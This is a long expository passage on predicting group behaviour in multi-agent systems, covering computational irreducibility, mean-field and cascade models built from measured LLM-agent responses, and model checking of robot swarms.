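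Such a run may still take a long time, and there may be no quicker way to get the result. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method predicts its state after many steps with much less work than going through the steps. He argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that this is common among systems whose behaviour looks complex. Edmonds and Bryson call much the same property "syntactic complexity". They cite pseudo-random number generators as evidence that it exists, because these simple programs produce output that is very hard to predict without running them.

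However, complex-looking behaviour doesn't prove that a system is irreducible. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. From a random starting row, the result looks disorderly, but after 1,024 steps a cell is 1 if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was 1 at the start, and 0 otherwise. Looking up those two cells replaces about a million updates. For most systems to which people apply Wolfram's idea, nobody has proved that such a shortcut is impossible.

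Complex behaviour may also be less common than the famous examples suggest. Fromm estimates in *On Engineering and Emergence* that only about 2 to 5% of the 256 simplest one-dimensional automata are really complex, depending on the classification.

In 1997 Bedau defined weak emergence as covering group states that can be derived only by simulation. The Game of Life contains both weakly emergent facts and ordinary ones. A two-by-two block of live cells lasts forever if nothing disturbs it, and we can prove this without simulation because each live cell has three live neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. A five-cell pattern called the R-pentomino grows and changes for 1,103 steps before it settles into stationary and blinking pieces, with six gliders flying away. People learned this by running the pattern, and no one knows a more direct way to derive it from the rules.

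One completed run is enough to establish what happens to the R-pentomino. As with Reynolds's boids, though, that run can't be used to predict what will happen from a different starting pattern, even one that differs by a single cell.

### What remains possible

Showing that something cannot be proved for all systems does not rule out proving it for some of them. Werfel and colleagues' compiler for brick structures and the self-stabilising network programs both come with guarantees, because each approach accepts only certain requests or programs.

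A computer can also answer questions about the unlimited future if the agents and their environment have finitely many states, because it can explore every reachable state. Ten agents with three states each have 59,049 joint states, which a laptop can examine almost instantly. Twenty agents with 16 bits of memory each have $2^{320}$ joint states, about $10^{96}$, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Strictly speaking, undecidability doesn't apply to real swarms, because they all have finite memory, but examining $10^{96}$ states is impossible in practice.

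A coarse feature of a system may also be predictable even when the details aren't. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks, reduced each block to a single value, and looked for a new rule that predicts the block values without using the original cells. They found such rules for 240 of the 256 simplest automata, including Rule 110.

Rule 146 is an example one can check by hand. A cell at 0 becomes 1 if exactly one neighbour is 1, and a cell at 1 stays at 1 only if both neighbours are 1. The row is divided into blocks of three cells, and a block is called full if all its cells are 1. In the table, every cell outside the five blocks starts at 0.

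| Step | Cells | Full blocks (1 = full) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 010 111 111 111 001 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 100 011 111 110 110 | |
| 2 | 010 101 111 100 000 | |
| 3 | 000 000 111 010 000 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

The coarse rule, which always holds, is that a block is full after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours are full now. Under Rule 146, three adjacent cells can all be 1 only if those three and the cell on each side were all 1 one step earlier. Applying this three times shows that all nine cells in the three blocks were 1 three steps earlier. A row of 101 full blocks therefore shrinks to one after 150 steps and disappears by step 153, whatever happens around it.

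This prediction is exact but narrow, because it treats 010, 101 and 000 as the same. From a random start, only one block in eight is full, and nearly all of these soon disappear, so the coarse description correctly predicts almost all zeros while the cells continue to change. A coarse description is useful only if it keeps the feature that the designer needs to predict. The rate equation for the puck task kept the share of red robots but not which robots were red. This was enough for that task, but it would not be enough for a designer who needs a red robot in every room.

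### Whether designers have to experiment

Edmonds and Bryson conclude that complex multi-agent systems need an experimental method. Reusable code should come with testable hypotheses about its behaviour and a record of the test conditions, the number of runs and the statistical significance of the results. Anyone using the code in other conditions would run new tests and add them to the record.

Their undecidability proofs only weakly support this conclusion, because experiments have the same limit. If no program can determine whether an agent's store will ever be empty, watching the system for a month can't show that it never will be. The proofs show that formal methods are incomplete, but not that testing covers the cases those methods miss.

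Edmonds and Bryson's stronger argument, which doesn't depend on the theorems, is that a proof relates a program to its specification, but the specification may not describe what people need or where the system will operate. People also change their behaviour in response to a system, so a program that detects fraud leads to new kinds of fraud. No analysis done beforehand can fully anticipate this. A proof about idealised robots also can't reveal that dust will block a sensor, as happened to Werfel and colleagues' building robots.

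Experiments are least useful for rare failures, since a designer would need about three million faultless runs to support a claim that fewer than one run in a million fails. A result may also stop holding just outside the tested conditions. The aggregation rule that gathers 20 robots fails with 15, and tests with 20 and 25 robots would not reveal this. If designers recorded the tested range, as Edmonds and Bryson propose, the next user would at least know that nobody had tried 15.

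They also criticise Wooldridge and Jennings's advice to use no more than about ten agents, keep them simple and limit their communication. They object that such limits exclude the changeable environments where people will need these systems. The objection is fair for software that has to work with programs from many owners. But in a warehouse where one operator controls every robot, the same limits may be worth accepting to keep the system small enough to check exhaustively.

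Fromm reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. He argues that finding a simple rule behind a complex pattern is the central problem of science, so the repeated cycle of design and simulation he recommends is the scientific method applied to an artificial world. He admits that this approach depends on human creativity and does not guarantee that a solution exists. It is also so informal that he doubts whether one version of it deserves to be called a method. He compares it to a joke procedure of giving the problem to a graduate student and locking the door until the student has solved it.

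## Predicting the group from measurements of one agent

The rate equation for the puck task was easy to write because the designer had chosen the rule by which robots change colour. No one writes such a rule for an agent built on a language model, but we can estimate how likely the agent is to make each decision in a given situation by describing the situation and asking for its decision a few hundred times. A macroscopic model can then use these probabilities in place of the rule. Where this works, we can predict the group's behaviour without simulating every step, which is impossible for a computationally irreducible system.

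### Measure, model, solve, compare

The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure how one agent responds to each situation that it can meet in the group.
2. Put the measured response into a macroscopic model.
3. Solve the model to predict what the group will do.
4. Run the full group, with a real agent in every position, and compare the result with the prediction.

The fourth step can require many queries, and a run with a thousand agents may need several thousand. Researchers can carry it out for a few cases and, if the predictions are accurate, use the model for the rest.

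The comparison tests the model only if the model could have failed it. Brambilla and colleagues adjusted their aggregation model until it matched the simulations, so the match is weak evidence for the model. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) avoids this problem by fitting its model only to individual decisions, not to the group's behaviour.

Itkin also checks beforehand whether the group outcome depends on the agents' decisions. One of his examples is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language-model agents play households and decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. The simulation reproduces Okun's law, a relation between unemployment and economic output, which people often cite as a sign of realism. Itkin found that the simulation's accounting produces this relation even when the households follow a policy with no behaviour in it, so a model can predict Okun's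 law in this economy without predicting anything about the agents.

### How much a group varies around its average

A macroscopic model usually predicts an average, and a particular run can differ from it. Suppose that each of $N$ robots independently shows red with probability $p = 0.2$. The average share of red is 0.2 for any number of robots, but the standard deviation of the share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

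which is about 0.09 for 20 robots and 0.013 for 1,000. With 20 robots, at most one shows red about 7% of the time. With 1,000, the number of red robots stays between 175 and 225 about 95% of the time.

The formula assumes that the robots choose independently. If the 1,000 robots form ten blocks of 100, and all the robots in a block always show the same colour, the standard deviation is 0.13. The large group is then less predictable than 20 independent robots, although its average is still 0.2. Relying on large numbers to smooth out random variation therefore requires knowing how closely the agents follow one another.

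### When every agent sees the whole group

In mean-field theory, the simplest kind of macroscopic model for interacting agents, each agent responds to the average condition of all the others. This is a crude approximation for robots that sense only their neighbours, but it's nearly exact if every agent receives the same information about the whole group.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) studied a group of this kind in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. Each agent holds one of two opinions with meaningless names, such as "k" and "z". At each step, one randomly chosen agent receives a list of all the other agents' opinions and replies with the opinion it wants to support. It has no memory and isn't told its own current opinion. Most models slightly preferred one name to the other, so the experimenters swapped the names at random to cancel this out.

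Let $m$ be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when everyone holds the first opinion. De Marzo and colleagues measured the probability $P(m)$ that an agent chooses the first opinion. For nine of the ten language models they tested, the results roughly followed the curve

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[1 + \tanh(\beta m)\bigr],$$

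where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number $\beta$, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. An agent with $\beta = 0$ tosses a coin, and one with a very large $\beta$ nearly always joins the larger side.

If the lead of the first opinion is $m$, agents that update will on average produce a lead of $\tanh(\beta m)$. The group therefore settles where

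$$m = \tanh(\beta m).$$

For small leads, $\tanh(\beta m)$ is almost the same as $\beta m$. With $\beta = 0.9$, a lead of 0.10 shrinks to 0.09 once everyone has responded to it, and then fades away. With $\beta = 1.1$, it grows to 0.11 and keeps growing to about 0.5, where three-quarters of the agents agree. $\beta = 1$ is a tipping point, because a small change there in how strongly agents follow the majority moves the group from an even split to a clear majority. With $\beta = 2$, about 98% of the agents end up on the same side. The equation doesn't determine which side, since a group that starts evenly split can go either way.

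This calculation treats the group as infinitely large, but in a real group complete agreement also depends on chance. If $\beta$ is 2, about 2% of the agents hold the minority opinion at any moment. In a group of 50 that is one agent, so all the agents will soon agree at some moment. In a group of 1,000 it is about 20, who will practically never all change sides at once. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group reaches full agreement quickly only if $\beta$ is greater than about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

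Most of the models also followed the majority less strongly in larger groups, so a value of $\beta$ measured with 50 agents doesn't hold for 500. Combining both effects, De Marzo and colleagues estimate that full agreement becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

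The full simulations broadly agreed with the theory. In 20 runs with 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement every time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. The evidence for large groups is limited to three runs of GPT-4 Turbo at 500 agents and one at 1,000. The curve also depends on the opinions having neutral names. When the choice was between "yes" and "no", the models' bias towards "yes" was too strong to remove by swapping the names, and the formula no longer fitted.

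Itkin argues that what each agent perceives largely determines whether a model of the average agent will work. If all the agents react to the same signal, the model's error comes from random variation and falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of agents. If different agents see different things, part of the error can remain however large the group is.

Suppose an agent's probability of sharing a post is the square of the fraction of agents it sees sharing it. Half the agents see 10% and share with probability 0.01, and the other half see 50% and share with probability 0.25. On average, they share with probability 0.13. A model that shows every agent the average of 30% predicts 0.09, and adding more agents doesn't close the gap. When Itkin gave each household in the simulated economy its own slightly wrong reading of the economy, the error in predicting how many would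 work stayed at 0.018 for populations from 100 to 3,200.

### A thousand agents and a post

On a social network, each agent sees only what its contacts do. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked which measurements of a single agent are enough to predict how far a post will spread through the network.

Every agent ran on mistral:7b, a small language model that anyone can download. The prompt told the agent that it was a social-media user trying to maximise engagement, showed it a post, and stated how many of the peers it followed supported the post. The agent then answered yes or no to sharing the post. Two of the four posts were about migration, one was about defunding the police, and one was about the right to own a gun.

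The 1,000 agents were connected in one of three kinds of network. In two, agents were linked at random, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. In the third, a Barabási–Albert network, agents joined one at a time and each linked to three existing agents. A few agents in this kind of network collect very many contacts. The average was close to 6, but the best-connected agent had 155.

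At the start, a randomly chosen fraction of agents, the seeds, share the post. In each round, if more of an agent's contacts have shared the post since its last decision, the agent decides again whether to share it. Agents can't undo a share. The cascade ends when a round produces no new sharers. Baumann and Starnini ran 100 cascades for nearly every combination of post, network and seed fraction, using 12 seed fractions in most cases.

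They also measured a single agent's response separately. Let $f(m,k)$ be the probability that an agent shares in one decision when $m$ of its $k$ contacts have shared. For each post and each pair of $m$ and $k$, they gave the model the same prompt 200 times and counted the yeses. Covering every number of contacts that occurred in the networks took about two million queries per post.

An agent may get several chances to share, so $f$ isn't yet the probability that it ends up sharing. Suppose an agent shares with probability 0.2 when one contact has shared and, if it declined, with probability 0.5 when a second one has. It declines both times with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, so it shares with probability 0.6. In general, the probability that an agent has shared by the time $m$ of its contacts have done so is

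$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1 - f(j,k)\bigr),$$

where the product is the probability of declining every time. Baumann and Starnini call $F$ the effective response.

### From one response to the whole cascade

Whether an agent shares depends on whether its contacts share, which in turn depends on their own contacts. Baumann and Starnini handle this circularity with a theory by Gleeson and Cahalane, which reduces the problem to a single number $q$, the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that ends up sharing.

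One starts with a guess for $q$, the probability that each of an agent's other contacts shares. The effective response then gives the probability that the agent itself shares. Averaging this probability over the network and allowing for the seeds gives a new value of $q$. Agents with many contacts get more weight in the average because more links lead to them. The solution is a fixed point, a value of $q$ that the calculation returns unchanged. If one starts from $q = 0$ and repeats the calculation, $q$ rises to the smallest fixed point, which is where a cascade growing from the seeds stops.

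Suppose, for example, that every agent has five contacts, linked at random, and shares as soon as two of them have shared. With 5% of the agents as seeds, $q$ goes from 0 to 0.05, then 0.063, then 0.071, and levels off just below 0.10. The cascade ends with about 12% of the agents sharing. With 5.2% as seeds, $q$ keeps rising until it reaches 1, and everyone shares. The tipping point is about 5.1%.

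Close to a tipping point, the prediction is very sensitive to errors in the measured response. In the example with 5% of the agents as seeds, each additional sharer leads to about 0.9 further sharers on average, who lead to 0.81 more, and so on, for a total of about ten. If agents with only one sharing contact share 1% of the time instead of never, the same 5% of seeds reaches everyone. A measurement with 200 queries would record no sharing by these agents about 13% of the time, so even a careful experimenter could predict that a post will reach 12% of the network when it actually reaches all of it.

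Random variation also matters most near a tipping point. In Baumann and Starnini's full simulations, single runs at the jump either grew quickly or died out. The standard error was as high as 0.04 with 100 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 between runs. The average may therefore be far from the result of almost every single run.

### Why the number of contacts matters

Baumann and Starnini found that an agent's likelihood of sharing a post depended on how many contacts it had, as well as on the fraction of them that had shared. The agent shared at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had shared, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 30% of them had shared, while an agent with 152 contacts did so at about 10%.

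The choice of post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82% of the time if it was the gun post, but at most 23% of the time if it was any of the others. On the network with two contacts per agent, only the gun post's reach jumped suddenly as the number of seeds increased. It reached about 73% of agents with 1.6% of agents as seeds, whereas the reach of the other posts grew gradually.

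With the full measurement of $f(m,k)$, the theory closely matched the simulations for most posts and networks, including the seed fractions at which cascades tipped. Baumann and Starnini call this agreement expected. Each decision is an independent yes or no that depends only on the post and the two numbers in the prompt, and the experimenters had measured the probability of a yes for exactly those prompts. The agreement therefore confirms that the network theory works here but provides little evidence about agents that take more into account.

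The police post spread slightly more easily than predicted, and on both random networks its cascades were closer to a cruder prediction that ignored the number of contacts. Small errors in the measured response may explain this, since they would matter most near the tipping point.

The predictions failed badly when the number of contacts was left out. Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured responses into a single curve that depended only on the fraction of sharers, and gave this curve to every agent. On the Barabási–Albert network, the average error in the predicted final share over the seed fractions was then 0.17 to 0.38, depending on the post. This network had the largest error for every post.

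These figures partly reflect a poor choice of average. The average gave equal weight to every number of contacts that occurred in the network, so numbers of 10 or more received 94% of the weight, although only 11% of the agents had that many contacts. Baumann and Starnini also tried weighting each number of contacts by how often a link leads to an agent with that many. With these weights, the error on the same network was much smaller, between 0.04 and 0.15, but an error of 0.15 is still 15% of the population.

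They also tested a response measured in one large group, as in the work of De Marzo and colleagues, by giving every agent the response of the agent with 155 contacts. The post spread widely on every network from the smallest seed when agents responded to the same fraction of sharers, but hardly spread when they responded to the same number of sharers. A measurement that is accurate for one group can therefore be useless for a network in which agents have different numbers of contacts.

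No simple correction solves this problem. The error differed between posts by a factor of about two, even for the same network and a similar overall dependence on the number of contacts, because it depends on how agents respond in the situations that the cascade produces. The designer has to measure their responses in those situations, and the number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. A network whose best-connected agent has 1,550 contacts would need about a hundred times as many queries as this one.

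### Agents that remember

The agents in both these studies had no memory. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied agents with memory. In most of their experiments, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each chose a name from a list of letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. The prompt didn't mention a group, and agents were rewarded only for matching their current partner.

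All the populations settled on a single name, usually within about 15 rounds. When the only names were Q and M, agents with an empty memory showed no significant preference between them. But over 40 runs per model, the populations settled on one name more often than the other.

The cause can be seen in the first three meetings of an agent running on Llama 3.1 70B. The agent chose M 50.8% of the time in the first meeting and 48.7% in the second, and neither figure differs significantly from one half. An agent usually kept a name that had worked and switched to its partner's name after a failure. In the third meeting, the share of M rose to 56.3%, mainly because agents that had failed twice favoured M. Those that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. From then on, an agent's partners were slightly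 more likely to play M, which made M more likely to succeed.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that the collective bias is "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents". This is true of an agent tested with an empty memory, but their own analysis of the third meeting reveals the bias in a single agent, because they supplied the agent with a history. The practical difficulty is the number of possible histories. With two names, each meeting has four possible outcomes, so a memory of five meetings can hold 1,024 different histories. Measuring all of these is feasible, but with ten names there are ten billion.

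Memory therefore requires a larger measurement but does not necessarily rule it out. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) uses a similar game with limited memory, and Baumann and Starnini cite it as a case in which mean-field theory recovered the group's behaviour from the responses of single agents. In their own model, however, memory would invalidate the formula for $F$. The formula multiplies the probabilities of declining, which is correct only if declining once does not change an agent's probability of declining again.

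Ashery and colleagues also looked for tipping points in established conventions. Once all the agents agreed on a name, the experimenters added committed agents that always used the other one. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the language model and on which name was already established. The 2% was a single agent in a population of 48. With Llama 3.1, a population that had agreed on the weaker name abandoned it without any committed agents. An earlier experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%, which would have predicted these extremes poorly.

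Critics objected that such behaviour can't be distinguished from data leakage, in which a model reproduces what it read about the game during training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim was to study collective dynamics in a well-established setting, and cites the collective bias and the tipping points as results that the objection overlooks. The source of the agents' responses makes no difference to predicting this game, but it could matter a great deal for a less familiar task, because an agent that follows a remembered pattern in the naming game may respond quite differently when the pattern doesn't apply.

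### Agents that learn and move together

An agent that learns changes its response while the group is running, so a measurement taken beforehand gradually goes out of date. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied this in a competition for a shared resource. In each round, seven agents decide separately whether to claim one of $C$ places, for example at a charging station. If more than $C$ agents try, the system is overloaded.

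The simplest agents claim a place at random with probability $C/N$, where $N$ is the number of agents. In more elaborate populations, agents use small language models to predict demand from recent rounds. These agents may also use different models from one another, learn whether to follow or oppose their model's prediction, and form groups. Johnson could calculate the overload mathematically for populations whose agents all started out identical, but relied on simulation for the mixed ones.

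The coin-tossing agents caused the least overload when places were scarce, but with plentiful places the mixed populations that learned did best, causing almost no overload. The crossover came at a ratio of capacity to population of about 0.5, and Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents. He argues from this that the ratio determines whether more sophisticated agents help or harm, and that a designer can know the ratio before deployment.

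Johnson explains much of this by how closely the agents follow one another. If seven agents act independently, the variance of demand is proportional to 7. In the simulations with groups, the agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. If each group acts as a unit and independently of the others, the variance is proportional to $3^2 + 3^2 + 1^2 = 19$. If all seven move together, it is proportional to 49. He argues that this variance drives overload when places are scarce, but how often demand exceeds capacity also depends on average demand. With two places and an average demand of two, seven agents that all move together overload the system in about 29% of rounds, slightly less often than independent agents do, although each overload involves all seven.

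The designer also gave the coin-tossing agents an advantage unrelated to their simplicity by setting their coin to $C/N$, which made their average demand equal to capacity. With two places for seven agents, they still overload the system in about 32% of rounds. With five places, they do so in 36%, because they still aim for full use. The agents that formed groups kept average demand at three or four even when more places were free, which helps explain why they rarely caused an overload once capacity rose above that level. If a third of the agents usually tried, instead of about half, the crossover would probably occur at a different ratio.

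The ratio is therefore a useful first estimate for this game, but the evidence doesn't support a general law. The language models had at most 410 million parameters, and the experimenter programmed the rules by which agents formed groups. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups on their own. Measuring the agents at the start would not have been enough, because within about 50 rounds learning had turned seven agents with evenly spread tendencies into two opposing groups.

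### Context that nobody measured

In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that collective behaviour "cannot be reliably inferred solely from the individual agents". They base this partly on the collective bias that Ashery and colleagues found. Baumann and Starnini's cascades are a counterexample, but only because a short prompt contained everything that could affect an agent's decision.

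A deployed agent usually has more information. It may have a persona, a record of earlier conversations and the actual text its contacts wrote, and its response may depend on who wrote it. Each of these factors can multiply the number of situations to measure. Ten personas and ten kinds of sender would turn two million queries per post into 200 million. Replacing the language model with a new version would require measuring everything again.

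A designer can reduce the work by finding which parts of the context matter. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) propose changing one feature of the interaction at a time, such as what agents can see, the order in which they act or how much they remember. If the group's behaviour changes, the feature probably belongs in the measurement. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding detail to the measured response until the predicted and simulated behaviour agree. Both approaches need simulations of the full group, so they save effort only if the designer can reuse the resulting model for many networks or groups.

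The effect of one condition can also depend on others. Leaving out a persona may make no difference when a group is far from a tipping point, but determine the outcome when the group is close to one. A designer who tests each feature separately under ordinary conditions could therefore discard one that matters when conditions change.

### Groups too small for an average

Many practical teams of language-model agents have only a few members, and mean-field predictions are often unsuitable for them. If four agents each choose between two opinions, one agent switching changes the share holding each opinion by 25 percentage points, so the group can never be split 60/40, even if that is the predicted average.

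But a more exact calculation is possible for a small group. Four agents that each hold one of two opinions have only 16 joint states. If the agents have no memory, the designer can measure how likely each agent is to change its opinion in each state, then directly calculate the probability of every outcome, including the rare ones. This works even if the agents differ or see different information. But the number of joint states doubles with each additional agent and reaches about a million for 20 agents.

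## Verifying a system of fixed size and of any size

Examining every joint state of a small group can support a guarantee as well as probabilities. If no joint state the group can reach violates the requirement, no run of the model will violate it. Model checking automates this search, and the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) found it to be the most widely used approach to verifying robots.

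### What has to be written down first

A model checker needs a model of the agent, a model of its environment, a description of how they interact, and a property to check. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, define an agent by its possible states, its starting state, its actions, a protocol that gives the actions available in each state, and a function that gives the next state after each action.

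In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012), Dixon, Winfield and colleagues built such a model for the alpha algorithm, which uses radio to keep a swarm of robots together. Each robot drives forward and regularly counts the robots within range. If the count falls below a threshold $\alpha$, the robot turns round. Once it has enough neighbours again, it makes a random turn so that the swarm doesn't collapse in on itself.

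Their model has these parts:

- Agent: a robot has a position, one of four directions, and one of two modes (driving normally or trying to rejoin the swarm).
- Environment: the robots move on a small square grid that wraps round, so a robot that leaves at the top comes back at the bottom. Each square holds at most one robot.
- Interaction: a robot detects others in the eight squares around it and steps aside if the square ahead is occupied. A separate rule determines which robots move at each step.

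The property is a formula in temporal logic. $G$ means "at every moment from now on" and $F$ means "at some moment from now on". Two properties of a swarm are

$$G\,(e > E) \qquad \text{and} \qquad G\,F\,\mathit{con}_i .$$

The first is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. Here, the swarm's energy $e$ never falls to $E$ or below. The second is a liveness property, meaning that something good keeps happening or eventually happens. Here, robot $i$ may at times be connected to fewer than $\alpha$ others, but there is always a later time when it is connected to at least $\alpha$.

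A single state that violates a safety property is enough to refute it. Liveness properties, such as the requirement that a disconnected robot eventually reconnects, are harder to refute because after any finite part of a run the robot might still reconnect later. In a model with finitely many states, however, every infinite run revisits a state, so a model checker can look for a loop in which the robot is never connected.

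### Checking every run

In its simplest form, model checking works as follows:

1. List all the permitted starting states.
2. For each state, find every possible next state. There can be several if a robot makes a random turn or the order of moves is open.
3. Add any new states to the list and repeat until no new ones appear.
4. For a safety property, look for a bad state in the list. For a liveness property, look for a loop in which the good event never happens.
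5. If there is one, report a path that leads to it. Otherwise the property holds in every run of the model.

With $\alpha = 1$, three robots on a 5 × 5 grid and all robots moving at once, Dixon and colleagues' model checker reported this path (each pair of numbers is a column and a row):

| State | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 3 connected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) north | (0,1) north | (1,0) south | Yes |
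| 2 | (0,1) north | (0,2) north | (1,4) south | No |
| 3 | (0,2) north | (0,3) north | (1,0) north | No |
| 8 | (0,2) north | (0,3) north | (1,0) north | No |

Robot 3 turns back as soon as it loses contact, but all three robots now drive north at the same speed, so it never catches up. Robots 1 and 2 don't react because they have each other as neighbours. State 8 is the same as state 3, so the sequence repeats from there. The failure matches a flaw that roboticists already knew about, in which a robot or group linked to the rest by a single connection can break away. Dixon and colleagues also reproduced it in a separate simulation without a fixed grid size. Doubling the radio range or raising $\alpha$ to 2 didn't remove the failure.

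The verdict for two robots depended on the rule about who moves when:

| Who moves | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| Any robot at any time, as long as each keeps getting turns | Fails | Fails |
| Each robot once per cycle, in any order | Fails | Fails |
| Each robot once per cycle, in a fixed order | Fails | Fails |
| All robots at once | Holds | Fails |

Dixon and colleagues expected the first rule to be the most realistic, since real robots have no common clock. But it allows one robot to take hundreds of steps while another stands still. They settled on simultaneous movement because the real robots drive at almost the same speed and check their connections several times per step. The physical argument is reasonable, but they made the choice after seeing the verification results. The result for two robots depends on that choice.

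*Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) modelled the same algorithm differently. With two robots moving in a fixed order on a 5 × 5 grid, the property held, whereas Dixon and colleagues had found a failure. The paper leaves open whether either model is wrong. With three robots on that grid, the property failed because a robot can repeat the same unhelpful random movements forever. Ordinary model checking counts this as a failure because it treats a random turn as a free choice. But if each turn has an independent 50% chance of being unhelpful, an endless run of unhelpful turns has probability zero. A designer should therefore look at the reported path before rejecting an algorithm.

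### How the number of states grows

On a 5 × 5 grid, a robot has 25 positions, four directions and two modes, which gives 200 states. Two robots have 40,000 joint states, three have 8 million and ten would have about $10^{23}$. When all robots moved at once, Dixon and colleagues' checks on an ordinary computer of the time took under a second for two robots. Checks for three robots took up to an hour on this grid and longer on a 6 × 6 grid. In the symmetry study, which allowed up to five days per check, the number of robots also limited what could be checked more than the size of the grid did.

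The same difficulty arises in models with continuous movement. In one set of nine settings, *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) reports that verification always succeeded for one and two robots but gave no result for three robots after 60 seconds.

If the robots are identical, one can count how many are in each state instead of recording the state of each robot. Twenty agents with five states each have $5^{20}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$, joint states. The number of ways to divide 20 identical agents among five states is only

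$$\binom{24}{4} = 10{,}626.$$

For 100 agents, the same calculation gives about 4.6 million counts in place of roughly $10^{70}$ joint states.

Counting the robots in each state doesn't record which robot is in which state. Suppose that exactly one of three robots is disconnected at every moment. If the robots take turns, each one keeps reconnecting and the liveness property holds. If robot 3 is always the disconnected one, the property fails. The counts are two connected and one disconnected in both cases, so they can't show whether the property holds.

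Counting also discards position, unless position is part of an agent's state, in which case counting reduces the number of system states much less. Twenty robots with the 200 states of the alpha model still have about $10^{28}$ possible combinations of counts. Counting is therefore most useful when an agent's behaviour depends on its current activity rather than its exact location.

### Hundreds of foraging robots

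Foraging meets this condition if we assume that robots find food at random. In Konur, Dixon and Fisher's *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* (2010), a robot is searching, grabbing a food item, carrying it home, going home without food, or resting. Searching and grabbing each use 50 units of energy per time step, and a delivered item provides 250. By counting the robots in each state, Konur and colleagues could check swarms of 100 to 500 robots, whereas they would have struggled with even tens of robots modelled individually.

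They checked a safety property while food became steadily scarcer. With probability 1, the energy of a swarm that started with 2 million units never fell below 1.9 million. In another check, they let the probability of finding food take any value from 0 to 1. The swarm stayed at or above its initial energy from time 2,000 to time 10,000 with probability 0.59.

Besides counting the robots, Konur and colleagues replaced their random choices with average flows between states, rounded to whole robots. Once the size of the swarm and the probability of finding food are fixed, the model as they describe it appears to have no randomness. The 0.59 therefore seems to be the share of parameter settings under which the swarm breaks even or gains energy, rather than the chance that a particular swarm does. This roughly fits their simulations, in which swarms gained energy when the probability of finding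 food was above 0.5 and lost it when it was below.

The guarantee about 1.9 million units would likewise cover only the average behaviour, not the random variation around it. Rounding could also distort the results for a small swarm. With 20 robots and a probability of 0.01, an average of 0.2 robots change state per step, which rounds to none. A counting model can avoid both problems by keeping the full probability distribution for the number of robots that change state, but it then takes longer to check.

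*Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking* (Konur, Dixon and Fisher, 2012) extended this work. Dixon's lecture slides, *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms* (2015), report that the model gave results similar to those of the original foraging study at the same settings, but had no state for avoiding collisions. This omission could matter a great deal in a crowded arena, as it did for the aggregating robots of Brambilla and colleagues.

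### Why no method covers every size

Proving that a system of 20 robots has a property does not prove that a system of 21 has it. Parameterised verification tries to prove a property for every number of agents at once. Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that this problem is undecidable in general, even when the system has finitely many states at each size.

Agents can serve as the tape of a Turing machine. Suppose that $n$ agents stand in a row, each storing one square of the tape, and that they run the machine until it halts or needs more than $n$ squares. A model checker can determine whether a group of a given size ever reaches the halting state. If the machine halts, it uses only finitely many squares, so some large enough group reaches that state. If it never halts, no group does. A method that could decide whether groups of every size avoid the halting state would therefore solve the halting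 problem, which no algorithm can do.

This construction gives each agent a fixed place in the row. Several restrictions prevent agents from forming a usable tape:

- For identical agents that interact only in pairs, with any two able to meet, German and Sistla showed in 1992 that the problem is decidable.
- For identical agents in a ring that pass round a single token carrying no information, Emerson and Namjoshi showed in 1995 that checking rings of up to five agents is enough for several common kinds of property.
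- For agents that broadcast to all the others, Esparza, Finkel and Mayr showed in 1999 that safety properties are decidable but liveness properties aren't.

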